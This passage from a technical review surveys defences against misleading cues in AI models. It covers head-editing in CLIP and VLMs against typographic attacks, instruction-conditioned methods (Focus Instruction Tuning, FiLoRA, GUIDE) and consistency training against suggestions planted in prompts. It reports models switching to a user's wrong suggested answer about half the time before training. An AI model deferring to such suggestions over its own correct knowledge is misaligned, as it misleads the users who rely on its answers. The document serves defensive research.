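The selected heads respond to the shape of writing, whether or not it is readable. Ranking heads using scrambled letters instead of real words gave nearly the same order in one model (correlation 0.98) and a similar order in another (0.79). Removing these heads therefore suppresses useful writing as well as misleading writing.

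### What the edits cost when text matters

Hufe and colleagues measured this cost by having CLIP match pictures of words with a list of candidate words.

| CLIP model, smallest to largest | Words read before | Words read after | Gain on objects with a pasted word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5% | 25.0% | +19.9 points |
| ViT-L | 65.8% | 35.5% | +20.3 points |
| ViT-H | 63.5% | 51.3% | +21.3 points |
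| ViT-G | 65.1% | 51.4% | +22.1 points |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% | 54.5% | +16.7 points |

The smallest model lost more than half of its reading accuracy and ViT-H lost about a fifth, though both improved about equally at recognizing objects. All five models could still match some of the words, so the edit weakened the information about them in the class token without removing it. Hufe and colleagues recommend the edited models only where misleading text is a greater danger than the loss of reading accuracy.

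Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by suppressing a head only when it responds strongly. They record the average size μ of the head's contribution on photos without text, and its standard deviation σ. For a new photo with a contribution of size φ, they suppress the head if

(φ − μ) / σ > θ,

where θ is a threshold chosen for each model. With μ = 2, σ = 0.5 and θ = 1, they would suppress the head whenever its contribution exceeded 2.5. This cut the largest model's loss on plain photos from 3.3 points to 0.4. On average, accuracy on RTA-100 was 67.7%, about two points lower than with the heads always off.

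This switch depends on the picture, not the question. A photo of a road sign would trigger it whether the user asked what kind of object was there or what the sign said. In the second case, it would suppress the writing the user needed. Liu and colleagues did not measure the effect on reading.

An instruction to ignore text can apply to one question and not the next. An encoder edit is a list of heads to suppress, so a developer could get some of the same flexibility by switching it on only for certain requests. But the system would have to determine from each question whether the writing mattered, and the encoder would have to process the photo again whenever that changed. Some questions also require both reading text and recognizing an object, such as "What is the object next to the sign that says Exit?" Mao and colleagues retrained an encoder to take an instruction, so it doesn't need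 a separate switch.

Hufe and colleagues also tried finding text with a detector and blurring it, which was more effective than editing the encoder at stopping CLIP from using the text. On photos with pasted words, accuracy averaged 76.8% across the five models with blurring, compared with 72.4% with Dyslexify and 52.3% with no defence. Blurring changed accuracy on plain photos by at most 0.3 points. However, it requires running the detector on every photo, whereas removing heads adds no work once a developer has chosen them.

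### Edited encoders inside larger models

The gains in CLIP may not carry over to VLMs, because Dyslexify protects only the class token. Hufe and colleagues point out that models such as LLaVA also use the patch vectors, which Dyslexify leaves unchanged. For VLMs, the two 2026 papers therefore set the selected heads' output to zero at every position. The table gives the results from *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* on RIO-Bench's multiple-choice questions about objects in photos with misleading words.

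| Model | Original encoder | Edited encoder | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63.0% | 63.9% | +1.0 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.1% | 71.7% | +1.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 65.0% | 66.1% | +1.1 points |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.2% | 58.5% | +0.2 points |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 53.1% | 53.1% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.4% | 46.1% | +1.7 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48.2% | 49.8% | +1.5 points |

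These gains, which the paper calls substantial, are small compared with the 12 to 23 points that the same method added in CLIP on RTA-100. Qwen3-VL-8B scores about 95% on the same questions without misleading words, so the edit closed only about 6% of the gap. Mixed training on RIO-Bench closed the gap completely in the same model.

The November paper found similar gains in the Qwen and Gemma models and almost none in InternVL, but its control weakens the case for the edit. In Gemma-3-12B, removing the selected heads raised accuracy on the easy questions from 50.7% to 51.7%, while removing the same number of random heads raised it to 51.8%. The two edits also scored about the same on medium questions. Removing the selected heads did better only on the hard questions, scoring 46.9% compared with 46.0% for random heads and 46.7% for the unedited model. Liu and colleagues tried one random set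 per difficulty level, so they don't claim that their selection is better than chance in VLMs.

The gains in Qwen3-VL-8B were too consistent to be luck, but the paper reports no random-head test for that model. Some of the improvement could therefore come from disturbing the encoder in general rather than from suppressing written text.

One likely reason for the small effect is that a VLM can read the written word without relying on the class token. In CLIP, all image information has to pass through that token, and a few late heads carry the word to it. A VLM's language component receives the patches directly, and those covering the letters contain information about them from the start. Removing heads in the last fifth of the encoder may come too late to remove that information. No one has yet tested this explanation by probing the patch vectors before and after the edit.

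### Whether the encoder results conflict

Editing the encoder raises scores on RIO-Bench, which seems to contradict the benchmark's training experiments. In those experiments, training the language component produced selective use of text, but training the encoder alone did not.

RIO-Bench has questions about both objects and writing, but the two 2026 papers scored their edited VLMs only on the multiple-choice object questions, with and without misleading words. An encoder that couldn't register writing would do very well on those questions, so the scores don't measure whether a model has learned when to read.

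Encoder training in RIO-Bench would also have counted as a success for LLaVA-1.5-7B if the model had been judged only on object questions, where it gained far more than any VLM did from the head edits. Waseda and colleagues called the training a failure because it made the model worse at reading, including on photos with misleading text added, where accuracy fell from 45.1% to 38.4%.

The findings are therefore compatible. Editing the encoder can make a model less sensitive to writing in general, but not selectively based on the question, because most encoders don't receive the question.

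Running the edited VLMs on RIO-Bench's questions about writing would show how much of their reading ability they lose. The loss could be small, since the gains on object questions were small. But an edit strong enough to bring those gains closer to CLIP's would probably also cause a loss like the one Hufe and colleagues measured.

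## Training models to obey instructions about evidence

Training can be more selective than editing the vision encoder. If the training examples include instructions about which evidence to use, a model can learn to rely on a cue under one instruction and ignore it under another. Users can then choose which evidence the model uses by changing the prompt, without retraining it.

### Labels that change with the instruction

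Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025) developed this approach, which they call Focus Instruction Tuning, for text-only language models in *Focus On This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*. Each training example combines an ordinary task with an instruction to focus on one feature, ignore another, or do both, and the correct answer depends on the instruction.

In one of their tasks, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious cue is the genre of the text, and each genre goes with one of the answers. Suppose government documents go with "contradicts". If a government document contains two sentences and the second follows from the first, the training answers are:

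| Instruction | Training answer |
|---|---|
| None | Follows |
| Focus on how the sentences relate | Follows |
| Ignore the genre | Follows |
| Focus on the genre | Contradicts |

A model that ignored the instruction would get at least one of these wrong, so the training rewards checking the instruction. The single-rule training in VLM-Fix gave models no such incentive.

The trained models could also follow some instructions about features they had not seen in training. Lamb and colleagues tested them on new genres and on new attributes of people in a set of questions about social stereotypes. For a new genre, only the instruction to ignore it is a fair test, because the model could not have learned which answer goes with that genre.

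The method requires someone to identify the spurious cue in advance and know which answer it suggests. It also trains the model to use the cue on request. In the stereotype questions, the model is trained to give the stereotyped answer when told to "focus on" a social attribute, which a developer might not want it to learn at all.

Chung and colleagues, who extended the idea to images and sound, object that this kind of test judges control only by the model's output. But when the genre and the sentences point to different answers, a model that switches between those answers on request has changed what it relies on, even if the test can't show how.

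### Separate updates for separate kinds of evidence

FiLoRA, which Chung and colleagues released in February 2026, gives the instruction a direct way to change the model's computation. Ordinary LoRA adds one correction to each chosen weight matrix. FiLoRA adds several, one for each kind of evidence, such as the meaning of the content, its visual appearance or its background. The original weights stay frozen. A small network reads the instruction and gives each kind of evidence a gate between 0 and 1, which sets how much of its correction the model uses:

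W′ = W + Σ g(I) ΔW,

where I is the instruction, g(I) is the gate for one kind of evidence, ΔW is the correction for that kind, and the sum runs over all kinds. The gates depend only on the instruction, so they are the same for every picture and in every layer.

Suppose a model's score for "horror film" depends on two numbers, 2 for evidence from the plot summary and 3 for evidence from the poster's style. The frozen weights are (1, 1), so the original score is 2 + 3 = 5. Training has produced a plot correction of (2, 0) and a style correction of (0, 1). The instruction "focus on the plot and ignore the poster's style" sets the two gates to 0.9 and 0.1:

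W′ = (1, 1) + 0.9 × (2, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (2.8, 1.1).

The score is now 2.8 × 2 + 1.1 × 3 = 8.9, and the poster contributes 3.3 of it. The opposite instruction swaps the gates, so the weights become (1.2, 1.9) and the score becomes 8.1, of which the poster contributes 5.7. The scores are similar, but the poster's share rises from 37% to 70%.

If the style gate were completely closed, the poster would still contribute 3, because the frozen weights already used it and a gate controls only what training added. To remove the original reliance, training would have to produce a correction with a negative weight on the poster's style.

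### Training on what the poster suggests

Like Focus Instruction Tuning, FiLoRA uses different labels for different instructions. One of its tasks is to name a film's genre from a plot summary and a poster. When the instruction emphasises the plot, the training label is the film's real genre. When it emphasises the poster's colours, typography or layout, the label is the genre those features suggest, which the researchers call a proxy label.

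Chung and colleagues obtained the proxy labels by prompting a frozen VLM to predict the genre from the restricted cues alone. They acknowledge that the VLM may not fully obey such a prompt, so they also restricted its input. The proxy labels matched the real ones in 68% of cases for films, and in 61% and 59% on two datasets of actors expressing emotions. In the other cases, roughly a third to two fifths of the total, the model had to give different answers under different instructions.

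The training can also include a small term that directly rewards the model for opening the gates an instruction favours and closing the others. On the film task, switching the instruction between "focus" and "ignore" moved the gates by an average of 0.42 for core evidence and 0.47 for spurious evidence. The gates therefore respond to the instruction, but if training rewarded that movement directly, it is weak evidence of what the model relies on.

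The researchers therefore measured how quickly the log-probability of the target answer changes when a gate opens or closes slightly. Core evidence means the features that should decide the answer.

| Instruction | Sensitivity to core gates | Sensitivity to spurious gates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on core evidence | 0.184 | 0.071 | 2.59 |
| Neutral | 0.112 | 0.098 | 1.14 |
| Ignore core evidence | 0.069 | 0.153 | 0.45 |

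The instruction reverses which group of gates matters more. The effect had the same direction with paraphrased instructions and with instructions that combined several requests, but the ratio under "focus on core" fell from about 2.6 with fixed templates to about 1.8 with the combined instructions. The neutral ratio varied by task, from 0.69 for film genres to 1.27 on one of the emotion datasets. The paper gives no error bars, so small differences between these ratios may be noise.

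The ratio also depended on how the researchers grouped the corrections. It was 2.47 when each group corresponded to a kind of evidence, 1.53 when the groups followed the model's architecture, and 1.08 when they were random, so gating alone doesn't produce the separation.

### Why sensitivity to a gate is not reliance on a cue

The worked example shows how gate sensitivity and cue reliance can differ. Opening the style gate from 0 to 1 adds 3 to the "horror" score under either instruction, so gate sensitivity is the same. But removing the poster evidence lowers the score by 3.3 under one instruction and by 5.7 under the other. In a real model, the log-probability isn't a simple sum, so gate sensitivity can change with the instruction, as the table shows. Gate sensitivity still measures only the effect of a correction that training added, and leaves out the poster's influence through the frozen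 weights.

The measure also does not capture the direction of the effect. If the style correction were (0, −1), opening its gate would reduce the poster's influence, but the measured sensitivity would still be 3.

FiLoRA's ratio of 2.59 can't be compared with prompting, because a model that receives only a prompt has no gates. The comparison therefore rests on another experiment, in which Chung and colleagues removed spurious features from the input and checked whether predictions stayed the same. FiLoRA's predictions changed less often than those of models using full fine-tuning, ordinary LoRA or a prompt alone, and its accuracy fell more slowly as more of the features were suppressed. This pattern held on all three classification datasets, although the paper shows these results only in graphs, without exact figures.

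This is better evidence than the gate ratio because it changes the cue itself. But a model that rarely changed its predictions for any reason would do well too. To rule that out, researchers would also need to remove core evidence and check that predictions change.

FiLoRA also changed what models wrote about photos. When told to focus on appearance, a model described "a girl in a bright blue shirt" on roller skates. When told to avoid appearance, it called her "a person", and it called a bird by the sea in another photo "an animal". The standard caption score stayed between 109.7 and 113.1 across the main instructions. But the wording of a caption doesn't show whether the model stopped using the bird's appearance or recognised the bird and chose a vaguer word.

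### Gates that also depend on the model's state

The follow-up from August 2026, GUIDE, keeps the separate corrections but lets the gates depend on what the model is processing. At each step, Han and colleagues compute

g(I, h) = σ(W_g[e; h]),

where e is a vector for the instruction, h is the model's current internal state, W_g is a trained matrix, and σ squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. The same instruction can therefore produce different gates for different pictures, and the gates can change as the model writes each word of a caption. On GQA, a set of questions about everyday photos, GUIDE has six corrections, for objects, relations, actions, attributes, backgrounds and people's demographic features. The models tested were mostly larger than FiLoRA's, with 30 to 38 billion parameters for the image tasks.

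The more important change is to the measure of reliance. Both papers call it "reliance sensitivity", but GUIDE's version is the average absolute change in the answer's log-probability when the researchers damage the evidence itself. They recolour objects or alter their texture to test reliance on appearance, and blur or mask the writing to test reliance on text.

Suppose recolouring a photo lowers the probability of the answer from 80% to 60% when the model is told to focus on appearance, but only from 80% to 72% when it is told to focus on actions. Measured as the change in the natural logarithm of the probability, the sensitivities are 0.29 and 0.11, a difference of 0.18. On GQA, the average difference between instructions to focus on meaning and on appearance was 0.19, yet the model gave the same answer under both instructions 93.8% of the time. GUIDE therefore gives some direct evidence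 that a model can change what it relies on without changing its answer.

This method changes the input, so it also works on a model without gates. Han and colleagues compared the full method with simpler versions and with a prompt alone. The last column gives the share of GQA predictions that stayed the same after the researchers damaged the evidence.

| Version | Change in reliance between instructions | Predictions unchanged |
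|---|---|---|
| Full GUIDE | 0.19 | 93% |
| Static gates | 0.10 | 86% |
| One shared correction | 0.07 | 81% |
| Prompt only | 0.06 | 79% |

The ranking was the same on the other five datasets. The version with one shared correction had also been trained on the task, yet it kept only two percentage points more of its predictions than the prompted model, so practice with the questions explains little of GUIDE's advantage. The comparison is not perfectly even, however, because GUIDE used six corrections on GQA, each of rank 8. If the shared correction also had rank 8, it had about a sixth as many trainable weights.

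The prompt alone changed reliance by 0.06, about a third as much as GUIDE. Some of that change may be a real response to the instruction, and some may be the difference any two wordings would produce. When the researchers plotted GUIDE's reliance patterns, paraphrased instructions grouped by meaning. The same check on the prompted model would help separate the two explanations.

GUIDE's predictions stayed stable under changes of background when it was told to suppress the background. As a control, the researchers also removed objects needed to answer the questions. This made the predictions much less stable under every instruction, so GUIDE had not simply become insensitive to changes in the picture.

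### What could teach GUIDE to obey?

In Focus Instruction Tuning and FiLoRA, the label can change with the instruction, so the model has an incentive to follow it. GUIDE uses only the original labels, so a model that ignored the instruction could still do well in training. If the answer to a question is "running", the model earns the same reward for "running" whether it is told to focus on actions or on clothing.

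The only other term in the loss pushes each gate towards 0 or 1. A gate at 0.5 adds 0.69 times a small constant to the loss, while a gate at 0.1 or 0.9 adds 0.33 times that constant. This term doesn't favour opening the appearance gate for an instruction about appearance. Han and colleagues write that the model learns the connection through the task itself and that they used rough localisation methods to help assign the corrections to kinds of evidence. But nothing in the loss they give ties the appearance correction to appearance, so it is hard to explain why GUIDE's reliance follows the instruction so closely.

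Two other results are puzzling. The paper gives the prompted model a gate-response score of 0.18 on GQA, but doesn't explain how a model with no gates can have one. And on all six datasets, outputs differed most between a neutral instruction and one to focus on meaning or text, even though gates and reliance differed least between these pairs. On GQA, answers matched 89.7% of the time for that pair, compared with 93.8% for the meaning and appearance instructions. Some answers may therefore have changed because the prompt contained a focus instruction, regardless of which evidence it named.

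The researchers also caution that the gates don't correspond to cleanly separated concepts and that damaging one kind of evidence can affect another. For example, replacing a background could blur the outline of the person in front of it. They tested GUIDE mainly on standard benchmarks. They warn that evidence control could hide a bias while leaving the output much the same.

GUIDE's five authors all worked on FiLoRA too, so neither paper is an independent replication of the other. Another group could provide one by applying GUIDE's damage test to an ordinary LoRA with the same number of trainable weights, trained on labels that change with the instruction. That would show whether the gates are necessary or the labels are enough.

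### Training a model to give the same answer with or without a cue

A simpler goal is to train a model to always disregard a cue. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, using two text-only models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The cue was a remark such as "I believe the answer is B" in a multiple-choice question. Consistency training teaches the model to respond to a question containing such a remark as it would without the remark.

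The researchers compared four ways of doing this on the same 1,213 questions:

- **Matching answers:** The model trains on questions with the cue, using its own answers to the same questions without the cue as the targets.
- **Matching activations:** Training brings the model's activations with the cue closer to those without it.
- **Matching attention:** Training does the same for the attention that each head gives to the parts of the question.
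- **Matching rates:** Reinforcement learning rewards the model for choosing the suggested letter about as often with the cue as without it.

All four methods made the models less likely to adopt wrong suggestions. On new questions that Gemma could answer correctly by itself, it switched to a wrong suggested answer 49% of the time before training and 9% to 26% of the time after, depending on the method. For Llama, the rate fell from 56% to between 4% and 35%. The training helped less with other kinds of cue. Across five kinds that it hadn't included, such as an answer planted earlier in the conversation, the method of matching answers left Llama's average rate unchanged at 42%.

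But sometimes the suggestion is right. The researchers took questions that the models got wrong without a cue, both before and after training, and added a right or wrong suggestion. The table shows how often the models chose the suggested answer before and after training when the suggestion came before the answer options.

| Method | Gemma: right suggestion | Gemma: wrong suggestion | Llama: right suggestion | Llama: wrong suggestion |
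|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching answers | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Matching activations | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Matching attention | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Matching rates | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. A test with only wrong suggestions would have shown a clear success and would not have detected the loss of useful information.

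The training objectives make this result likely, because a model can satisfy all of them by ignoring the cue. About a fifth of the training suggestions were correct, but these did little to teach the model to rely on suggestions, because the target was still the model's own answer without the suggestion. For Gemma, that target differed from the correct suggestion in 144 of 239 cases, so in those cases the training taught the model to reject a correct answer.

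### Attempts to make the training selective

Gupta and colleagues tried to correct this by changing the targets. In one version, they kept the model's own answer if it was right, replaced a wrong answer if the suggestion was right, and dropped the remaining examples. On Gemma, this preserved more of the useful influence but protected less against wrong suggestions. Gemma followed right suggestions 24 percentage points less often and wrong ones 23 points less often, compared with drops of 38 and 30 points under ordinary answer matching. On Llama, the new targets didn't clearly reduce how often the model followed wrong suggestions.

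"I believe the answer is B" reads the same whether B is right or wrong, so to use the suggestion selectively, the model has to judge it from what it knows about the question. The table covers only questions that the model couldn't answer unaided. The models still seemed to have some partial knowledge, because before training they followed right suggestions slightly more often than wrong ones, but the training did little to help them use that knowledge.

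In an image task, the prompt can supply the missing information. The mixed training in RIO-Bench could teach models when to read text in an image because the question shows whether that text matters. Consistency training provides no such signal. Huynh and colleagues trained a VLM to give the same answer with irrelevant extra images as without them, which raises the same concern. Their objective protects the model from distraction but doesn't reward it for using an extra image when the question requires one.

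Reinforcement learning with different rewards may do better. Gupta and colleagues point to work by Qian Wang and colleagues (2026), who used suggestions that were right half of the time and rewarded correct answers whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Their models kept their performance when the suggestion was right. Because the reward depends on correct answers, ignoring every suggestion is no longer the best strategy when a right one would help.

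### Cues in new places

The protection also depended on where the cue appeared. During training, the suggestion always came before the question. On Llama, matching activations removed 93% of the influence of wrong suggestions placed there, but only 7% when the suggestion came at the end of the prompt. Matching rates removed 97% before the question and 62% at the end. When the researchers trained the answer-matching method with suggestions in four different positions, it also worked at the end of the prompt, but it still didn't distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones.

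Training reduced how strongly suggestions affected the answer, but some of their influence survived, apparently because they still reached the answer through the same small set of attention heads. The researchers had identified these heads before this study. They took the errors that suggestions still caused after training and replaced the heads' activations with those from the same question without the suggestion. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, depending on the model and method, while doing the same to random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

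Some of the apparent resistance to suggestions had other causes. After training to match rates, Gemma chose option D for 54% of questions that contained no suggestion. A model biased toward D will follow fewer suggestions of A, B or C even if it has learned nothing about suggestions. Training Gemma on its own answers, with no suggestions in the prompts, also produced two thirds of the reduction that answer matching did. If the only comparison had been with the untrained model, the whole reduction would have seemed to come from consistency training.
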